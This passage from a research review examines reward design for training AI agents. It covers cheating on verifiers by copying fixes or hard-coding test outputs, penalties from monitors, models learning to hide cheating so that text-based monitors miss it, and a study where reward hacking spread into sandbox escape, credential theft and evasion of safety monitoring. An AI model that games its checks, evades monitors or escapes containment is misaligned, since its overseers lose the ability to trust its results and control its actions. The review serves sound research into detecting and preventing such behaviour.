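This version was not strictly outcome-only, because it gave a reward of −0.2 to attempts that left no usable patch to test. If only one attempt in a group of 16 failures left no such patch, dividing by the standard deviation turns its penalty into an advantage of −3.87. The ablations were all on AppWorld, so it is unknown how much of the software gain depended on this penalty.

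The training also used an anchor 100 times as strong, and it used groups of 16 because each attempt required more compute. The result supports the general approach in a second domain, but it does not test the effect of group size there.

### Tasks that more attempts do not reach

The formula for mixed groups assumes that every task has a fixed chance of success. If that chance is zero, even a large group will contain no successes. In *Selective Rollout*, Zhai and Wang (2026) sampled attempts at 100 household tasks in the ALFWorld simulator. With eight attempts per task, 25 groups contained no success, and with 16 attempts there were still 25. If the model had a 5 per cent chance of success on each of these tasks, doubling the group size should have cut the number to about 17. Many of the tasks were therefore probably close to impossible for the model. Sampling took about 95 per cent of training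 time in this setup, so doubling the group size would nearly double training time.

Larger groups brought modest gains in software repair too. In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on bugs that another model had planted in working code. In an early sample with four attempts per task, only 13 of 63 groups contained both successes and failures, and 47 contained no success. In a later pool of tasks, doubling the group size to eight raised the share of mixed groups from 49.4 to 55.3 per cent. Training with groups of eight raised the final scores by only 0.2 to 0.3 points.

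Training on a teacher model's solutions can help where more sampling does not. In the early sample, a stronger teacher model solved 17 of the 47 failed tasks at least once in four tries. Liang and colleagues trained the student on some of the teacher's solutions, then retested it on five tasks it had always failed. The student now had both successes and failures on three of them, so the reward for those tasks could stay outcome-only.

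*Tev* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same calculation as CANOPY but uses partial credit instead. Its agents do long tasks, such as rebuilding a damaged sales database, on which an untrained open model succeeds about 10 per cent of the time or less. At a success rate of 1 per cent, 92 per cent of groups of eight attempts contain no success. *Tev* therefore scores each attempt's progress from 0 to 1 and adds a quarter of that score to the final reward. In one group, all eight attempts had a final reward of 0, although one agent had built the complete database and only failed to submit it. The progress score distinguished that attempt from the other seven.

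The compute and time needed for each attempt strongly affect this choice. CANOPY's AppWorld run used 259,200 attempts and about 2,690 GPU-hours. *T1* (2026) trained an agent for long command-line tasks. Each batch took hundreds of hours of sandbox time, so it sampled one attempt per task. It used a critic and rewarded the number of checks passed. For an agent that operates phone apps, *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation* (2026) reports that 168 updates with dense rewards matched or beat 336 with only a final reward.

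A developer can also combine detailed rewards with more attempts per task. *CM2* (2026) rewards tool-using agents with a checklist and still found that larger groups of attempts consistently earned higher rewards. Distributing attempts unevenly can also save computing. In *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) make a few trial attempts at each maths problem, then use the remaining attempts on problems with mixed results. This matched the accuracy of standard methods with 1.5 to 4 times fewer attempts.

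### Reward recipes by model size

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) reached a conclusion that seems to contradict CANOPY's. They trained models of three sizes to plan trips that satisfy a budget and other constraints, using groups of eight attempts per task. The dense reward gives credit for each constraint satisfied, the intermediate reward gives credit for satisfying a whole category of constraints, and the staged reward starts dense and later counts only complete success.

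| Reward | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete success only | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% |
| Whole categories | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Dense | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% |
| Staged | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that small models benefit from staged rewards, that larger ones do better with dense rewards, and that outcome-only rewards are not enough. Their results are less decisive, since the success-only reward scored only 1.1 to 3.3 points below the best reward at each model size. With 1,000 test tasks, each score has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, before counting variation between training runs.

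All these models had first learned from successful example trajectories, which gave the success-only reward some successes to reinforce. The group size stayed at eight, so the study does not show whether 32 attempts would have removed the remaining gap. Denser rewards did not make hard tasks useful on their own. With the staged reward, the 3-billion-parameter model reached 25.9 per cent when it trained only on hard tasks, compared with 49.9 per cent when it trained on a mix.

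The dense reward also lowered scores outside trip planning. On seven sets of factual questions, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 41.9 per cent before reinforcement learning, 38.7 per cent after training on complete success and 36.7 per cent after training on the dense reward. Rewarding whole categories gave 42.9 per cent.

### Success and conduct

CANOPY's results concern task completion, not how the agent worked. Attempts became shorter during training without a length penalty, but Pu and colleagues do not report how often calls failed or the agent broke rules.

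Sampling more attempts per task can reduce one source of bad behavior. In a small group of attempts, a pointless tool call may appear mostly in the successful ones by chance, and training then reinforces it. Such chance correlations are weaker in a larger group, but an outcome-only reward still doesn't penalize the call.

The effect is worse for a forbidden shortcut that raises the chance of success. In Shen's experiment, training on the task reward alone made the model far more likely to exceed its limit on outside requests. Sampling more attempts per task would give the model a more reliable signal that exceeding the limit increases its reward.

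## Penalties for detected cheating

An agent can sometimes pass the verifier by cheating, such as by copying a repository's known fix. Developers can block the action in the environment, repair the verifier so that the exploit no longer passes, or subtract a penalty from the reward when a monitor detects cheating. A monitor is a separate program or model that scores each attempt for signs of cheating.

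Suppose two of eight attempts at a task cheat and pass, while the other six are honest and fail. After division by the standard deviation, the advantages are:

| Response | Reward for cheating | Cheating attempts | Honest failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Exploit blocked, or verifier repaired | 0 | No update | No update |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Penalty of 2 | −1 | −1.73 | +0.58 |

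Blocking and repair remove the reward for cheating but do not discourage it. A penalty can discourage it, but in this group only if cheating then scores lower than an honest failure. A penalty of 0.5 has no effect here because the division restores the gap to its original size.

The choice also depends on the exploit. Better tests can reject a program that only prints the expected answers, but no test can reject a copied fix, because the copied code is correct.

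### Blocking the route to a known fix

Qwen faced the copying problem with Qwen3-Coder-Next, which found new ways to retrieve known fixes as training went on. Qwen could not cut off network access, because agents need it to install packages and read documentation.

The Qwen team added a rule that blocks any tool call that appears to be fetching a code repository from the internet. The agent receives a message saying the action is prohibited. The team inspected trajectories manually and reported that the rule effectively eliminated the cheating. However, it gives no cheating rates from before and after the change, and inspectors can find only the exploits they recognise. A rule based on the wording of a call could also miss a new way to cheat or block a legitimate download.

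The message lets the agent continue with an honest attempt. But if that attempt succeeds, the update also reinforces the blocked call, so the model may keep trying the exploit and could use it wherever no rule blocks it. A penalty on the tokens of the blocked call, like the one Qwen applies to malformed calls, would counter this.

### Repairing the verifier

The Qwen team uses an agent to build the environment and checking script for each task. These agents sometimes took shortcuts too, so the team automatically filters out verifiers that do not work. A second agent removes ambiguous tasks and tests that do not match the problem.

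*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts past cases of cheating into eight recurring types of flaw and introduces BenchJack, a system that directs coding agents to search benchmarks for them. A developer could audit training environments the same way before an agent learns to exploit their flaws.

Repairing an environment takes time, and sometimes the only safe choice is to stop using it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Most of the training has resumed, but some environments will stay paused until someone reviews them manually. Developers can also change the training tasks. For example, COBALT's developers added examples with false tests to reduce hard-coded answers.

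### HackTrace's penalty

In October 2026, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, tested penalties for detected cheating. They trained Qwen3-8B on programming-contest problems, with up to three turns per attempt. The model could read the expected outputs of the tests it had failed but could not change the tests, so it could cheat by writing a program that recognised the test inputs and printed the right answers. The reward was

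$$R = V - \lambda\psi$$

where $V$ is 1 if the program passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise, $\psi$ is the monitor's score from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty.

Their monitor is a small classifier that uses the model's internal states, the numbers the model computes as it writes each token. They trained it to recognise attempts to cheat, including failed ones. Monitors trained only on successful cheating were much worse at recognising attempts. When the model could edit the tests, these monitors had an area under the curve of 0.13 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.96 to 0.998 for monitors trained on all attempts.

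Training lasted 120 steps, with eight attempts at one problem in each step. Every 20 steps, Jiang and colleagues tested the model on 60 other problems, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each passing program was honest. The table gives averages over steps 20 to 120 at $\lambda$ = 10, with 95 per cent intervals for the penalised runs:

| Source of the penalty | Passing programs that cheated | Attempts that passed honestly |
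|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 8.3% |
| Internal states | 1.5% (1.0–2.1) | 30.8% (29.1–32.3) |
| Self-report | 3.9% (2.1–6.2) | 32.8% (31.2–34.4) |
| Features of the code | 2.5% (1.5–3.5) | 34.8% (33.2–36.2) |
| Words in the code | 4.7% (2.9–6.8) | 29.0% (25.8–31.5) |

The self-report monitor adds a question about whether the model responded truthfully, supplies the fixed answer "Yes", and uses the model's internal states at that point. The code-feature monitor checks the program for patterns such as copied expected outputs.

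Each penalised figure averages 12 to 17 runs, which is stronger evidence than reward experiments usually provide. The paper also gives 93.4 and 5.0 per cent for training without a penalty, but the penalties make a very large difference whichever figures are used. Training with the monitor based on internal states gave the lowest average cheating rate, while training with the one based on code features produced more honest passes.

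A solution that passes the visible tests without cheating can still be incorrect. With a strong penalty, only about 16 to 17 per cent of attempts passed honestly and also passed a set of hidden tests, compared with 3 to 6 per cent without a penalty. The unpenalised model did better on the visible tests alone, passing them in more than half of its attempts, compared with about 31 per cent for the model penalised through its internal states.

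The prompt also encouraged cheating by telling the model to pass the tests by any means necessary and that printing the expected outputs counted as success. Before any reinforcement learning, 22 per cent of attempts used a shortcut with this permission in the prompt, compared with 0.9 per cent when Jiang and colleagues removed it. The penalties therefore worked despite an explicit invitation to cheat, but the 85.1 per cent figure does not show how often agents cheat in ordinary training.

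In this setting, better tests would probably have removed most of the incentive to cheat. Jiang and colleagues collected 20,792 shortcuts with tests the model could not edit, and only 150 of them also passed the hidden tests. A penalty is more useful when a better test cannot separate cheating from honest work, such as when the model copies a fix.

### Why weak penalties failed

Jiang and colleagues also varied the penalty's weight. These runs included training problems whose visible tests contained a deliberately wrong answer, so that an honest solution could not pass. With an earlier version of the monitor based on internal states, the results over the same 120 steps were:

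| Weight $\lambda$ | Passing programs that cheated | Attempts that passed honestly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

The monitor had little difficulty recognising the cheating, but at $\lambda$ = 0.5 cheating still received a higher reward than failing honestly. Programs that cheated and passed had an average monitor score of 0.88, so their reward was 1 − 0.44 = 0.56. Failed attempts had an average score of 0.16 and a reward of −0.08.

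At $\lambda$ = 1, the average reward was 0.11 for cheating and −0.05 for failing, so cheating still earned slightly more. With those monitor scores, the two would be equal at a $\lambda$ of about 1.2. Yet the cheating rate had already fallen a lot at $\lambda$ = 1, probably because some groups included attempts that passed honestly.

In a group with two cheating passes, two honest passes and four failures, the cheating attempts get an advantage of +0.47 at $\lambda$ = 0.5 and the honest passes get +1.42, so the update still reinforces cheating. At $\lambda$ = 1, the honest passes get a reward of 0.99, which raises the group's mean reward to 0.25. The cheating attempts fall below that mean and get an advantage of −0.32. In a group with no honest passes, cheating attempts would still get a positive advantage.

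With longer training, the results at the two lower weights moved further apart. At $\lambda$ = 1, cheating had stopped by steps 260 to 360, and 21.3 per cent of attempts passed honestly (12.7–29.3). At $\lambda$ = 0.5, 94.8 per cent of passing programs cheated over steps 140 to 240 (87.0–99.5), and only 3.4 per cent of attempts passed honestly (0.2–8.8).

The results also depend on the monitor. At $\lambda$ = 1 with an earlier version of the self-report monitor, 50.9 per cent of passing programs still cheated over steps 260 to 360, though the interval runs from 17.5 to 83.8. At $\lambda$ = 0.5, this monitor did better than the one based on internal states, and Jiang and colleagues could not explain why.

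### Evasion and empty programs

Penalising a model for detected cheating may teach it to hide the cheating instead of stopping. Live Science's *Punishing AI doesn't stop it from lying and cheating* reports that OpenAI researchers found this in 2025 when they penalised a model whose written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat.

The HackTrace penalty based on words in the code led to this kind of evasion. Cheating programs had often named the shortcut in a comment, which made them easy to detect. By step 240, the monitor's area under the curve on the model's own passing programs had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14, so it usually rated honest programs as more suspicious than cheating ones. Over steps 121 to 240, 46 per cent of the passing programs in training cheated. Most of those shortcuts had no comments, and the monitor scored 339 of the 344 below 0.5.

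A few runs accounted for much of this. On the held-out problems, the cheating rate averaged 19.8 per cent over steps 140 to 240, with an interval from 0.5 to 47.6. These runs did not use the monitor based on internal states as a penalty, but it still flagged 96 per cent of the shortcuts.

Some monitors based on text may still work. Under the penalty based on code features, only 1.2 per cent of passing programs cheated over the same later steps (0.3–2.3), and 33.3 per cent of attempts passed honestly (30.2–36.4). A model can easily leave out a comment and still cheat, but it will find it harder to print a known answer without including that answer somewhere in the program. These runs lasted at most 360 steps, so longer training might have defeated the other monitors too.

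A monitor can also do damage by flagging honest work. With the earlier self-report monitor and $\lambda$ = 10, honest passing programs lost an average of 1.99 late in the first 120 steps, about twice what they earned for passing. In the runs that continued to step 360, 90 per cent of attempts on the held-out problems produced no program at that step, compared with just over 20 per cent under the penalty based on internal states. The cheating rate at that step was zero, so the training would have looked successful if judged by that rate alone.

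Better training labels largely fixed the problem. After Jiang and colleagues retrained the self-report monitor on more complete labels, the model passed honestly in 26.2 per cent of attempts over steps 260 to 360, compared with 6.2 per cent with the earlier monitor. A cap on the penalty might also help, but cheating would still have to receive less reward than honest failure.

When Anthropic restarted its paused environments, it modified the monitoring classifier for reinforcement learning so that the model would have no reason to learn to evade it. One way to do this would be to use detections to find faulty environments without lowering the reward of the attempts that exposed them.

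### Writing new penalties during training

A fixed monitor may not recognise exploits that appear later in training. Cursor changed the reward in response to Composer's broken calls and evasive questions. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that automates this kind of response, using one language model to write new penalties and another to apply them.

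Their tasks are not agentic. The model writes replies to counselling patients or short stories, without using tools. Since no program can verify the quality of this work, the main reward comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer. The total reward is

$$R = r_{\text{RM}} - 0.5\sum_j h_j$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score and $h_j$ is 1 if the response shows the unwanted behaviour $j$.

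Every five training steps, a large model checks 32 recent responses for habits that the reward model seems to reward. It can add one penalty each time, but only if the habit appears in responses to at least two different prompts. The system drops a penalty once no sampled response triggers it. In the counselling task, the system produced 20 penalties over 200 steps.

Baldo and colleagues measured quality on separate benchmarks, with these results:

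| Benchmark score | Reward model only | With evolving penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, best checkpoint | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| Counselling, end of training | 3.39 | 3.84 |
| Stories, best checkpoint | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Stories, end of training | 56.0 | 60.8 |

Without penalties, the reward model's scores kept rising while quality declined. By the end, about 60 per cent of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and nearly every story contained the word "galactic". With evolving penalties, the reward model's scores ended lower, but the benchmark scores were higher and fell less from their peak.

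The method may be slower to catch rare exploits. If 10 per cent of responses show a habit, regardless of the prompt, a sample of 32 responses to 16 prompts has about an 84 per cent chance of including it in responses to at least two prompts. At 1 per cent, the chance is about 4 per cent. An agent that discovers a way to cheat could therefore repeat it many times before the system writes a penalty.

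For coding agents with a pass-or-fail verifier, the penalty would also have to be larger, because a successful exploit penalized by 0.5 would still earn more reward than an honest failure.

### What spreads beyond the training tasks

Cheating in training can also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. For *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (August 2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a model the size of Anthropic's Claude Opus on 80 of the company's real training environments that they knew were exploitable. They consider this a plausible proxy for what could happen if a developer made no serious effort to prevent reward hacking.

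The model learned to cheat in those environments and behaved much worse in some new ones. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it broke out of its isolated environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to obtain an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, give advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader, and try to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat. Before this training, the model never carried out unauthorised attacks in the cybersecurity tests.

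The model still appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or when misbehaving would not have earned a high reward. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the current task. Ordinary tests of its behaviour therefore gave little sign of the problem.

Qi and colleagues did not compare ways of preventing the cheating, but other experiments suggest that penalizing cheating or removing the exploits from the environments can limit the spread of misalignment. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, an earlier Anthropic study by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), models that learned to cheat became misaligned in other ways, but misalignment scores did not rise in a run with a penalty for reward hacking. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reproduced the spread of misalignment in an open-source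 environment, with four or five runs per setting. When the model learned about the exploits from its prompt, training in environments without the exploits reduced misalignment.

*Shallow Beliefs* also reduced misalignment by telling the model during training that the exploit was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. This changes what the model learns from cheating but does not remove the reward for it. The HackTrace prompt gave similar permission, but Jiang and colleagues measured only cheating and success on programming problems, so their results do not show whether the penalties changed the model's behaviour elsewhere.

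### Cheating rates in released models

Released models differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published rates from a benchmark of 25 scenarios in which an agent could cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both had 4.1 per cent. The rates for Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were 50.9 and 62.8 per cent, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. In its report, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan says developers should aim for a rate very close to zero, because agents have chances to cheat many times a day.

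Cheating rates also depend heavily on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reported in October that Claude Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 11 per cent on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety. That was the lowest rate, and the next lowest was 39 per cent.

Neither benchmark isolates the effect of reward design. The models differ in their training data, environments and safety training as well as in their rewards, so a low cheating rate could come from better verifiers, penalties for cheating or something else. To separate these causes, a developer would have to train copies of the same model on the same tasks, using a different response to cheating for each, then test them all in environments that still reward cheating.
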